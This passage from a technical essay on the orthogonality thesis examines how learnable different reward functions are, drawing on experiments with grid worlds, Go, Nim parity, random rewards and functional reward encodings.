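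Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001), as summarised by Igel and Toussaint, proved that the theorem holds for a smaller set of equally likely objectives if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any objective's scores among the candidates always produces an objective that is also in the set. In the three-candidate example, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of objectives meet this condition. With four candidates, only 31 of 65,535 do. Any realistic limit on how sharply scores can change between neighbouring candidates violates the condition, because a shuffle can put the best score next to the worst.

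Even a structureless reward map on the grid violates the theorem's condition when the candidates are routes. Suppose each cell gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random. Two routes that share their first seven moves pass through the same seven cells, so their returns differ by at most 1, although returns can range from 0 to 8. The agent can therefore learn a lot about one route by trying the other. The theorem holds for the narrower problem of finding the cell with the highest reward on such a map, if the agent can inspect cells in any order. Millidge's appeal to the theorem is best read as an analogy, since a reinforcement learning agent looks for good routes and not just good cells.

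*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) tests mathematically whether simple goals are easy to learn. It replaces the uniform average over objectives with one that weights each objective in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler objectives count more. Some algorithms do beat others under this weighting, but the advantage is limited because the expected number of evaluations needed to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

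The difficulty comes from needle-in-a-haystack objectives, which score 1 for a single candidate and 0 for all the others. On the grid, specifying which of the 65,536 sequences scores 1 takes only 16 bits, whereas specifying a typical patternless objective takes about 65,536. Yet no algorithm can find a randomly placed needle in fewer than 32,769 episodes on average. Everitt and colleagues caution against too much pessimism, since the constant of proportionality in their bound may be tiny in practice.

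They contrast this with supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from examples. In that setting, a preference for simple answers is enough for learning on simple data, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* also points out. A reward can therefore be simple enough for a network to fit easily and still be very hard for an agent to find.

### Independence at a price

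An intermediate view is that independence comes in degrees and takes compute. Millidge himself holds a version of it. He describes a trade-off curve from fully swappable planners to narrow specialists, and expects different designs to fall at different points along it. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, he argues that a human-level AI would probably combine direct optimisation, which searches for a good action when it needs one, with amortised optimisation. A commentary, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, suggests treating the two as ends of a spectrum instead of separate categories.

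A mixed design on the grid might use a world model to add up the rewards it expects over the next two moves, then rely on stored values for everything after that. Suppose its stored values come from training on the far corner, and the reward then changes to 1 for every step spent in the starting cell. The pure policy from earlier leaves the cell and collects 0. The mixed agent calculates that staying for two moves earns 2, compared with the 1 its old values predict for heading to the far corner, so it stays and collects all 8. If the new reward is instead for staying in the top-left corner, four moves away, the reward is beyond the agent's two-move lookahead at the start, so the agent follows its old values.

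Looking further ahead would fix this, but each extra move multiplies the number of sequences to check by four. There are 16 sequences of two moves, 256 of four and 65,536 of eight. A planner that can list all the states avoids this growth, but some environments have too many states to list. The agent therefore needs more computation to adapt to a new reward the farther away that reward is.

DreamerV3 is also only partly tied to its reward, since its world model learns mostly from observations while its actor and critic learn a policy and value estimates for a single reward. Results on reward-free exploration show that preparing for any reward, rather than one known in advance, multiplies the episodes needed by the number of states in the general case. It requires essentially no extra episodes when a modest number of features describes both the environment and the reward.

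I find this intermediate view the most plausible of the three, mainly because those results show that what it takes to make competence independent of the goal ranges from almost nothing to more than is practical.

 

Millidge considers the slope of the trade-off curve the important unknown, but he doesn't estimate it in his essay. He expects a few fully general systems if independence requires little sacrifice at high levels of ability, and a very large number of specialised ones if it requires a lot.

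### Where the two sides part

An agent's failure to learn is stronger evidence that competence depends on the goal when the agent encounters the reward regularly than when it has to find the reward by luck. On the grid, the sparse and dense rewards call for the same behaviour, so the difference in how much training they need comes entirely from the feedback. Someone who thinks competence is independent of the goal can also attribute a failure to find a well-hidden reward to the difficulty of the goal itself, which Yudkowsky's exception for intractable goals already covers.

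The network may be unable to represent what the reward requires. A planner handles smooth and structureless maps equally well, so if a network with plenty of reward data fails only on the structureless one, the problem is in the learner. If a larger network or longer training closes the gap, the result favours the view that competence can be independent of the goal, but that some goals require more capacity or training.

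The two sides also disagree about whether one agent can cover all rewards. One attempt to build such an agent uses functional reward encodings, which give a trained agent a summary of the reward as an extra input. Success would support orthogonality at runtime, but only for the kinds of reward tested, because an agent that performs well on thousands of smooth random rewards may still fail on a structureless one.

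Finally, a reversed goal may not be a fair control, even though multiplying a reward by minus one leaves its smoothness unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of its description. On the grid, reversing the sparse reward raises the number of winning sequences from 70 to 65,466. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, the average search then falls from 923 episodes to just over one.

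## Fitting the value function: why networks learn some objectives far more easily

An agent can find a reward easily and still fail to learn it. It has to turn the rewards it collects into a value function, which in a large environment means estimating the values of states it has never visited. Most experiments mix this difficulty with exploration, because an agent that explores badly also collects poor data. Researchers can avoid exploration by computing the correct values themselves, training a network on the values of some states and testing how well it predicts the others.

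### Collecting fruit on a grid

Laroche and van Seijen (2018), in *In Reinforcement Learning, All Objective Functions Are Not Equal*, did this with a small game on a five-by-five grid. Each episode starts with five fruits in random cells, and the agent has to collect them all in as few moves as possible. A state consists of the agent's cell and the cells that still contain fruit, which can be any 0 to 5 of the other 24. The number of states is therefore

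25 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,5)] = 25 × 55,455 = 1,386,375

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k cells out of 24. This is too many for a small sample to cover, but each state is simple enough that a computer can find the best route by trying every order of the remaining fruits (at most 120).

The network had two hidden layers, of 100 and 50 units. It trained on 1,000 random states labelled with their exact values, fewer than one state in a thousand. To test it, Laroche and van Seijen had an agent always move to the neighbouring cell with the highest predicted value and counted the moves it took to collect all the fruit.

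They compared four training targets. In the formulas below, x₀ is the agent's position, x₁ to xₖ are the positions of the k remaining fruits, d is the distance in moves, σ is an order for visiting the fruits (starting from the agent, so σ(0) = 0), and γ is the discount factor. The last column gives the values for an example with γ = 0.8, where one fruit is one move to the agent's left and another is two moves to its right.

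| Target | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | −min over σ of Σᵢ d(x_σ(i−1), x_σ(i)) | −(1 + 3) = −4 |
| Discounted return | max over σ of Σᵢ γ^Dᵢ, where Dᵢ = Σⱼ₌₁…ᵢ d(x_σ(j−1), x_σ(j)) | 0.8 + 0.8⁴ = 1.21 |
| Summed decomposition | Σᵢ γ^d(x₀, xᵢ) | 0.8 + 0.8² = 1.44 |
| Vector decomposition | One output per cell: γ^d(x₀, xᵢ) if the cell contains fruit, 0 otherwise | 0.8 and 0.64 in two outputs, 0 in the rest |

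The travelling salesman target is the return the agent would get if every move earned a reward of −1 until the fruit is gone. The discounted return corresponds to a reward of 1 for each fruit. The two decomposed targets ignore the order of collection and value each fruit as if the agent were heading straight for it.

With 1,000 samples, the travelling salesman target was the hardest to learn, followed by the discounted return. The summed decomposition was easier than both, and the vector version was easier still. Laroche and van Seijen put the gain from decomposing the target at about a factor of ten. (Their abstract speaks of differences of several orders of magnitude, but the discussion of the results supports only the tenfold figure.)

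The network was large enough to represent the harder value functions, but it couldn't learn them from 1,000 examples. Laroche and van Seijen checked its capacity by training the same network with unlimited samples. Trained on either of the first two targets, it then did much better than even a perfect policy for the decomposed targets could.

The decomposed targets are probably easier to learn because they break into small pieces that each depend only on the agent's cell and one fruit's cell. There are only 25 × 24 = 600 combinations of these cells, so 1,000 states with up to five fruits each can include most of them several times. The best route, by contrast, depends on all the fruits at once, so moving one fruit can change the order in which the agent should collect the others.

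The decomposed targets are easier to learn but slightly wrong. With a discount factor near 1, they can trap the agent between fruits. Suppose four fruits lie two moves away, one in each direction, and γ = 0.9. The agent's cell has a summed value of 4 × 0.81 = 3.24. A step towards any fruit lowers this to 0.9 + 3 × 0.729 = 3.09, because it takes the agent further from the other three. The agent has to move, but on its next step it returns to the higher-valued cell.

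The discount factor also mattered: the network learned both the discounted return and the decomposed targets most easily at around 0.7 or 0.8, and the agent did worse on either side. With a low discount factor, values shrink towards zero a few cells from the fruit, and the network's estimates are too imprecise to separate good moves from bad ones. Values also become hard to tell apart when the discount factor is very high, and even common settings above 0.9 were worse than 0.8.

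The experiment used one small network on one small grid, and Laroche and van Seijen call the results preliminary. But it was unusually well controlled, because no agent had to search for the reward, the labels were exact, and every agent faced the same test. The amount of data needed still depended heavily on how the researchers wrote down the objective.

### Winning at Go or winning by more

Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, compared training a Go program to win with training it on the score, using a full reinforcement learning system. In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, and the margin doesn't matter. The strongest Go programs descend from AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself with a reward for winning. They often waste points late in a game because every win earns the same reward. Go programmers commonly believed that training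 on the score instead would not work, but Pasqualini and colleagues found no published evidence either way.

Researchers modified Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, to predict the final score difference on a 9×9 board. They divided this difference, a whole number from −81 to 81, by 81. They then compared the modified program with SAI, a related program that had trained on wins and losses over a similar number of games.

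The score-trained program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving after about 1.4 million games. It finished about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, a gap that implies it would win about one in 5,600 games between them. A larger network introduced after about 900,000 games did not meaningfully improve it. The program also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, although it had been clearly ahead in several of them.

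One problem with training on the score is that an agent maximising its expected score can prefer a gamble to a safe win. The score might still have been expected to speed up learning, since it seems to carry more information than a win or loss. If a quiet move wins by 1 point for certain, and an aggressive one wins by 20 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses by 20, the aggressive move has the higher expected score, 4 points, but loses 40% of the time. The program showed this pattern in the amateur's games, where it kept attacking in balanced positions to increase its lead when it could have settled for a narrow win.

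The Elo comparison therefore measures the score-trained program partly on a goal it was not trained for. Comparing the margins as well would be fairer. Even so, a perfect score-maximiser would win every game it could, since any winning margin is better than a loss. A program that loses clear leads against an amateur is far from maximising its score.

Other programs had already used the score without making it the main target. Pasqualini and colleagues describe KataGo, which maximises a mixture of its chance of winning and a nonlinear function of the margin, and SAI itself, which learns about the score indirectly from wins and losses.

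### What networks can memorise

A target with no pattern is the extreme case, and researchers in supervised learning studied it early on. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly relabeled every training image in CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. They expected training to fail or at least slow down a lot.

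The networks fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. One network, a version of Inception, matched 100% of the training labels, whether they were true or random. On new images, it scored about 86% after training on the true labels and about 10%, the same as guessing, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network memorised 95% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

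Random labels resemble a structureless reward map. If the comparison holds, a network could store such a map fairly easily for the states an agent has visited, but could not predict rewards in the rest. Competence would then depend on whether the agent can visit nearly every state. But Zhang and colleagues' networks had fixed labels and could go through the same images many times. A reinforcement learning agent's value estimates keep changing as its policy improves, and so do the states it visits, so the comparison needs to be tested on agents trained on random rewards, the subject of the next section.

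Later work showed that memorisation involves more than storing each example. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks learn simple patterns before they start to memorise, which would favour rewards with simple value functions when the training budget is fixed. It also found that some constraints on training hinder memorisation without much harming learning on real data. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) tested networks that were trained first on random labels and then on new images. The earlier training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, so the networks had learned something about the images themselves.

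*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which perfectly memorise the same random labels still make substantially different predictions on new images. By analogy, two agents could learn the same structureless reward and agree in the states they had visited, but disagree in unseen ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that an inability to represent complex functions can't explain why networks succeed on real data, since the same networks also fit random labels. The check with unlimited samples in the fruit experiment also suggests that what a network can represent is a poor guide to what it will learn from limited data.

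### Nim, a simple reward with a difficult value function

We would not expect an agent to do well on unvisited states when the reward map has no structure. More surprisingly, a network can struggle when the reward is simply 1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it, even though a short calculation gives the winner.

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The nim-sum of the heap sizes determines which player can force a win. When the sizes are written in binary and lined up by place value, the nim-sum has a 0 for each column with an even number of 1s and a 1 for each column with an odd number. The player to move can force a win if the nim-sum is nonzero and loses against perfect play if it is zero.

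For heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, the calculation is:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column is even, so the player to move is losing. Any move changes one heap and makes at least one column odd, and the opponent can make them all even again. For example, if the player takes one counter from the heap of 3, the nim-sum becomes 1, and the opponent restores it to zero by removing the heap of 1.

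Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained agents on Nim using their own version of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. A policy network suggests moves, a value network estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The next added a heap of 11, and the largest added a further heap of 13.

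| Heaps | Positions | Value network's accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | Near 50% | About 94% |

Zhou and Riis compare the network with random guessing. By that measure, it does well with five heaps and learns essentially nothing with seven. The last column adds a stricter comparison, worked out from the rules, with a program that always predicts a win. On the five-heap board, the first four heaps always have a nim-sum between 0 and 7, and exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth heap cancels it. Only one position in ten is therefore lost for the player to move, so this program would also be right 90% of the time. The network's 90% accuracy is therefore not good evidence that it learned the rule. On seven heaps, the network did far worse than this program would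 on uniformly sampled positions, perhaps because self-play labels roughly half the positions in each game as losses.

The agents' moves are more informative. In the opening position with five heaps, the policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, it gave 97.4% to taking eight. The search had not found the winning move after more than four million simulations. In the opening position with seven heaps, the policy network gave all the moves about the same probability, and four million simulations did not find any of the three winning moves. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly from every position. Their five-heap agent had made good progress towards becoming a champion, but not an expert.

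Two further experiments suggest that the problem lay in the networks rather than the training method. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables and left everything else unchanged. On five heaps, the policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy network. The value table did no better than the value network, so only the policy result supports this explanation. In the second, they kept the board, the encoding and the reward but let each player take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, because the player who runs out of moves loses. The agent learned this within ten training iterations.

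### Why one hidden heap conceals the winner

Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to how hard it is to judge a Nim position from only part of the board. In chess or Go, a player who sees most of the board can usually make a decent guess about who is ahead, but in Nim, covering a small part of the board can make the rest useless for judging this.

Take the heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3 again and cover the last one, which could contain anything from 0 to 9 counters. The visible heaps have a nim-sum of 3, so the player to move is losing only if the hidden heap also contains 3. If all ten sizes are equally likely, the chance of this is one in ten. It would be one in ten for any other visible heaps too, so looking at them gives no information about who is winning. (This is exact for the largest heap. Covering the smallest, which contains at most one counter, often leaves the winner obvious.)

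A network normally learns by picking up partial patterns and combining them. In Nim, most partial patterns are worthless, and an estimate that leaves out one heap may be no better than one that leaves out all of them. Nim's value function follows a very short rule, but it is almost as hard to learn from parts of the board as a function with no structure.

Each digit of the nim-sum is an example of parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Training adjusts a network's weights using a gradient, which indicates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, summarise a theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues about how much this gradient depends on the function the network is supposed to learn. For a target drawn at random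 from a family of 2ⁿ functions on n bits, such as the parities of different subsets of the bits,

Var(gradient) ≤ C / 2ⁿ

where C does not depend on the target. With 30 bits, 2ⁿ is about a billion, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever function is the right one, and following it reveals almost nothing. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' own experiments, a standard network did no better than guessing once the strings reached 30 bits.

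The theorem assumes that all strings are equally likely, but parity can be much easier to learn from other training data. A recurrent network, which reads its input one element at a time, failed to learn parity from 100,000 random strings of 50 bits but succeeded when the lengths varied from 1 to 50. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a network trained by a standard method with added noise learns some parities in fewer steps if it starts with sparse inputs, in which few bits are set.

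Self-play in Nim provides something like this easy start, because heaps empty as the game goes on, but it also produces wrong labels. If a player in a lost position wins because the opponent blunders, AlphaZero-style training records the position as a winning one. In Zhou and Riis's simulations, which used strings ranging from sparse to dense, a recurrent network failed to learn parity on 100-bit strings when more than 5% of the labels were wrong. A poor network therefore stays poor, because its blunders produce wrong labels.

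Search can hide the problem in other games. Zhou and Riis set up a chess endgame that works like a small game of Nim and tested Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program, on it. Its policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%, but search corrected the mistake after examining a few positions. Search did not correct the agent's mistakes in seven-heap Nim.

Nim is a better test of the strong orthogonality thesis than a task with sparse rewards. Yudkowsky's exception for intractable goals doesn't apply to Nim, because anyone who knows the rule can find a winning move with pencil and paper. The agents also reached the end of every game, so they never lacked a reward. The extra difficulty comes from how these agents learn, so it counts against the idea that a standard deep learning agent becomes equally competent at any tractable goal, but not against Yudkowsky's thesis.

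### Adding the previous position

Riis (2026), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, tries changing the network's input. In Nim, including the previous position can make the calculation much shorter, even though the current heaps contain everything a player needs to know.

Suppose the agent leaves its opponent with heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero. The opponent reduces the 5 to a 4. In binary these are 101 and 100, so only the ones column has changed. The agent can bring the nim-sum back to zero by changing the ones column of another heap, for example by reducing the 3 to a 2. It doesn't need to recompute the nim-sum of the whole board, because comparing the positions before and after the opponent's move shows which columns to change.

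Riis tested this on boards with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. He trained two networks of nearly the same design on a million positions paired with the correct replies. The network given only the current position chose a winning move in about 8% of test positions throughout training. The one also given the previous position reached 54% after 23 passes through the data and 99.998% after 178. After 23 passes, almost all its mistakes were in the lowest binary digit of the change it made to a heap, and further training removed them.

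The improvement is strikingly large, but the test was easier than self-play. The networks trained on correct moves, whereas an agent in self-play would have to work them out from wins and losses. The previous position, given as extra input, was also guaranteed to have a nim-sum of zero, and much of the improvement depended on this. An agent starting from an arbitrary position has no such guarantee, and Riis doesn't claim that self-play would discover the trick. He also reports only one training run.

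Riis describes another solution that needs no previous position. A recurrent network could read the heaps one at a time and keep a running nim-sum, with a simple update for each heap. He proves that such a network could play perfectly if it could also reread or store the board, but he did not train one. Zhou and Riis's agents already used a recurrent network and still failed on seven heaps, so a suitable design is not enough.

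Riis's two networks had the same goal and the same training examples, but adding the previous position to the input raised the success rate from 8% to nearly 100%. Learnability therefore depends on the reward, the network and the input encoding together. The single-position encoding can also work well, since Zhou and Riis's agent used it to master the version of Nim with separate heaps in ten iterations.

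## Training agents on random rewards

People chose the rewards for Go, Nim and the fruit game, and rewards that people choose are unlikely to be typical of all possible rewards. Drawing the reward at random avoids this problem. The ideal experiment would train the same agent in the same environment twice, once on a smooth random reward map and once on a structureless one, and compare how many steps it needed to reach a near-optimal policy. A published experiment of exactly this kind is hard to find, but one paper comes fairly close. The rest of the evidence is indirect.

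### Scrambling the reward in a balancing game

In CartPole, a standard test problem, an agent moves a cart from side to side to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for every step before the pole falls. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the random-label experiment on images to this game. They split the pole's possible angles into three equal bins. With probability p, they multiplied a bin's reward by a random number between −1 and 1, so at p = 1 none of the original reward remained. Each random seed determined a fixed set of multipliers and the starting position. They trained a version of DQN for 10,000 episodes on either one seed or 100.

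The agents learned the random reward when there was one seed, but with 100 seeds they learned only what remained of the original reward, and their performance collapsed at p = 1. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau conclude that the network lacked the capacity to memorise so many random rewards. Another possible explanation is that there was almost nothing to learn, because the agent's input was the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, which mostly didn't reveal the seed. The reward in each bin would have looked like noise to an agent that couldn't tell the seeds apart, since the average of 100 random numbers between −1 and 1 is typically within about 0.06 of zero.

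This explanation works less well for Thrower, where a robot arm throws a ball into a box. The box's position depends on the seed, so an agent could use it to work out which multipliers apply. Agents trained with PPO still memorised the random reward easily with one seed but had much more difficulty with 100.

The scoring in CartPole is also a problem, because the researchers trained the agents on the random reward but evaluated them on the original one. An agent that finds a bin with a positive reward and stays there will keep the pole up, so it will do well on both. In an appendix, the researchers report that agents still performed quite well with all three bins randomised, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse in performance in the main text. An agent can also do well on its random reward and badly on the original. There is a one in eight chance that all three multipliers are negative,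 and the best policy is then to drop the pole as soon as possible, which would score terribly on the original reward.

Even a clean result would have been inconclusive, because a map with three bins still has structure. Neighbouring angles almost always have the same multiplier.

In another experiment in the paper, an agent starts in the middle of a hidden image of a handwritten digit, uncovers it piece by piece, and earns a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly. The researchers then replaced the correct labels with random ones, so knowing the label of one image did not help predict the label of any other. The agents could still memorise the labels of all 10,000 training images, though they needed a larger network to do so. They could not generalise to new images. This supports the view that competence can be independent of the goal if the network is big enough, but only for images the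 agent has seen, since no increase in network size would help with new ones.

### When a high score takes little skill

A reward function with no structure can be very easy to score well on. Suppose an agent can reach 100 states, each with a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and can stay in any of them. The 100 rewards divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 101 gaps of equal average length, so the highest reward averages 100/101, or about 0.99. An agent that visits each state once, remembers the best and returns to it will then earn about 0.99 per step on average, compared with about 0.5 for wandering at random. This strategy requires no generalisation and very little planning.

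The size of the environment hardly affects how many states an agent must visit to find a high reward. Even with ten million states, the best reward found averages 0.9 after nine visits and 0.99 after 99. Finding the single best state is much harder, since the agent would have to visit five million states for an even chance.

This works because many states are nearly as good as the best one. If only one state in ten million gave a reward of 1 and the rest gave 0, an agent that visited 99 states would have about a one in 100,000 chance of finding it. A harder test of a structureless reward map would give each state's reward only once, so the agent would have to plan a route through the good states instead of staying in one.

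An agent's performance can also improve after training on random rewards without the agent having learned those rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems and rewarded their answers by coin toss. In one set of 16 runs, a model's accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, and in the best run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. An earlier version of the model, trained on the same answers and coin tosses, gained 0.6 points on average. Mao and colleagues suggest that training on noise can bring out abilities a model already has. These gains in maths skill are no evidence that a model can become competent at a random goal, because every policy earns the same reward from coin tosses on average.

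Researchers also use fixed random rewards to help an agent explore. The method in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws a new random reward function for each episode, adds it to the task reward and gives the agent an input that identifies the function. The random reward has to depend on what the agent observes, because noise would not help it explore.

### Smooth rewards and dull behaviour

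Smooth rewards do not guarantee interesting behaviour. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots on random linear rewards, one of the simplest smooth families. The reward in state s was vᵀs, a weighted sum of quantities such as joint angles and speeds, with the weights given by a random vector v of length 1. The researchers had thought it plausible that such rewards would suit simple walking robots.

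Training one agent on 64 of these rewards was extremely difficult. In each training run, a robot called Cheetah learned little more than one way of running forwards and one way of running backwards. Swimmer barely moved. Ant, a four-legged robot, behaved erratically on all 64 rewards. Agents trained on a single random reward did no better, so the difficulty of learning 64 rewards at once can't explain the poor results.

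Achiam and colleagues compared these agents with others that had the same settings but earned rewards for behaving in ways that a second network could tell apart. They scored all the agents on how far they travelled and how often they turned, not on how much of the random reward they collected. If v mostly rewards a bent knee, the best policy may be to stand still with a bent knee. A robot that hardly moves could therefore have failed completely or learned its reward almost perfectly, so the experiment gives little evidence about how learnable these rewards are.

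### Summarising a reward in a vector

Random rewards can also be used to train an agent that has to switch between goals. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a short summary of the reward as an extra input. Their method, functional reward encoding (FRE), learns from a fixed collection of recorded movements without rewards, so the agent never has to explore.

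The summaries come first. At each training step, the program draws a reward function η from the reward prior, the distribution of reward functions on which the agent trains, and computes the reward in 32 recorded states. An encoder network takes in these 32 pairs of states and rewards, in no particular order, and outputs a vector z. A decoder network then has to predict the reward in eight other states from z. The two networks train together to maximise

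E[ Σₖ log q(η(sₖ) | sₖ, z) − β · KL( p(z | 32 pairs) ‖ u(z) ) ]

The sum runs over the eight other states and is higher when the decoder's predictions, q, are more accurate. KL measures how far the encoder's distribution for z is from u, the same standard normal distribution for every reward. With β set to 0.01, the KL term discourages the encoder from putting more information into z than the decoder needs.

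Frans and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a policy and a Q-function that take z as input. To give the finished agent a new task, a user labels 32 states with their rewards and the encoder converts them into z. The agent can act on the new task immediately.

The reward prior is an equal mixture of three families:

| Family | Reward |
|---|---|
| Goal-reaching | −1 for every step until the agent reaches a randomly chosen state |
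| Linear | A random weighted sum of the state's variables, where each weight has a 90% chance of being zero |
| Small network | The output of a two-layer neural network with random weights, clipped to between −1 and 1 |

A goal-reaching reward is sparse, so 32 randomly chosen states would almost never include the goal. Frans and colleagues make sure at least one of the states is the goal, which removes the problem of finding the reward.

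The paper leaves structureless rewards out of its prior, arguing that completely random functions lead to "incompressible representations" and citing the no-free-lunch theorem. If the reward in every state is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, the 32 labelled states carry no information about the other eight, whose rewards the decoder must predict. The decoder's best prediction for each is 0.5, with an average squared error of 1/12, whatever z is. If reward varies smoothly across states, it can do better whenever a labelled state is nearby.

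This is a good argument that an encoder can't summarise a structureless reward, but Frans and colleagues did not test how well an agent would do on one, and it might do surprisingly well. On average, the best of 32 labelled states has a reward of 32/33, or about 0.97. An agent that treats that state as its goal and stays there would therefore earn nearly the maximum without knowing anything about the rest of the map.

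### Scores in the ant maze

Frans and colleagues tested FRE in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot moves around a large maze. In the tests, they rewarded the robot for reaching goals, moving in a given direction, following one of three kinds of path, or being in high-reward parts of a smooth map made by a noise generator.

Frans and colleagues compared FRE with five other methods. Two learn only to reach goals, and the better one scored 40.0 on the goal-reaching test. The table below compares FRE with the other three, which could attempt every test. Like FRE, forward-backward representations and successor features let an agent take on new rewards without more training. OPAL, which learns a set of skills from recordings, can't do this, so they let it try ten skills in the actual task and keep the best one.

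| Test reward | FRE | Forward-backward | Successor features | OPAL, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-reaching | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 19.4 |
| Directional | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 39.4 |
| Smooth random noise | 21.3 | 9.7 | 8.5 | 27.3 |
| Path: loop | 67.2 | 46.6 | 13.6 | 44.4 |
| Path: edges | 60.0 | 23.5 | 2.2 | 85.0 |
| Path: centre | 64.4 | 70.3 | 39.4 | 58.1 |

OPAL scored higher than FRE on smooth noise (27.3 versus 21.3), but the standard deviations across training runs were 8 and 4, so the difference may be due to chance. OPAL also had the advantage of ten attempts.

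FRE's scores on the smooth noise map (21.3) and goal-reaching (48.8) can't be compared directly to judge which is harder to learn, because scores are normalised separately for different kinds of task and the same number can represent very different levels of skill. Suppose a robot moving at random scored 15 on the noise map and the best possible policy scored 25. FRE's 21.3 would then be 63% of the way from random to best. If the corresponding figures for goal-reaching were 0 and 100, its 48.8 would be only 49% of the way. The agent had also trained on goals and linear rewards but never on maps from the noise generator, so unfamiliarity could account for some of the gap.

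Comparisons between agents on the same test are much safer. Frans and colleagues trained agents on different combinations of the three reward families, all with the same training budget:

| Trained on | Goals | Directions | Smooth noise | Paths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Small networks only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
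| Goals and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |

The agent trained on all three families scored about 17 points lower on goals than the goals-only agent, and about 49 points higher on directions. This is roughly the trade-off that Millidge describes between specialists and generalists, but the generalist lost fairly little here, even though it had trained on only a third as many goals.

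Frans and colleagues conclude that performance scales smoothly as the training rewards become more diverse, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Adding rewards defined by small neural networks to a mix of goal and linear rewards raised the overall score by only 0.4, with a standard deviation of about 7.

The goals-only agent scored highest on smooth noise, which would make sense if heading for one good spot is a decent strategy on such a map. The differences are again too small to be sure that this agent is better.

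FRE supports the view that one agent can switch between goals at runtime, since it handled rewards it had not been trained on. But its competence at a new goal depended heavily on the reward prior, the kinds of reward used in training. The agent trained only on linear rewards scored 6.0 on goal-reaching tasks, and the one trained only on goal-reaching rewards scored 6.6 on directional tasks.

### Rewards built from features

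Successor features are an older way to make an agent switch rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the state:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

For a given policy, the agent learns ψᵢ(s, a), the expected discounted total of feature i after taking action a in state s. The Q-function for any choice of weights is then

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + … + w_dψ_d(s, a)

Suppose the five-by-five grid has two features, being in the top row and being in the right-hand column. After a particular first move, an agent spends an average of three steps in the top row and two in the right-hand column. If each step in the top row gives a reward of 1 and each step in the right-hand column gives 4, the move is worth 3 + 8 = 11 (with no discount). If the rewards change to 5 and −1, the move is worth 15 − 2 = 13, and the agent can calculate this without taking another step. These values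 are for one fixed policy, so a full system also has to learn how the policy should change with the rewards.

Forward-backward representations learn the features and the policies together. One network, B, converts each state into a vector, and a second network, F, predicts where the agent will go. For a new reward, the agent averages r(s)B(s) over a sample of states to get a vector z, then chooses the action a that maximizes F(s, a, z)·z.

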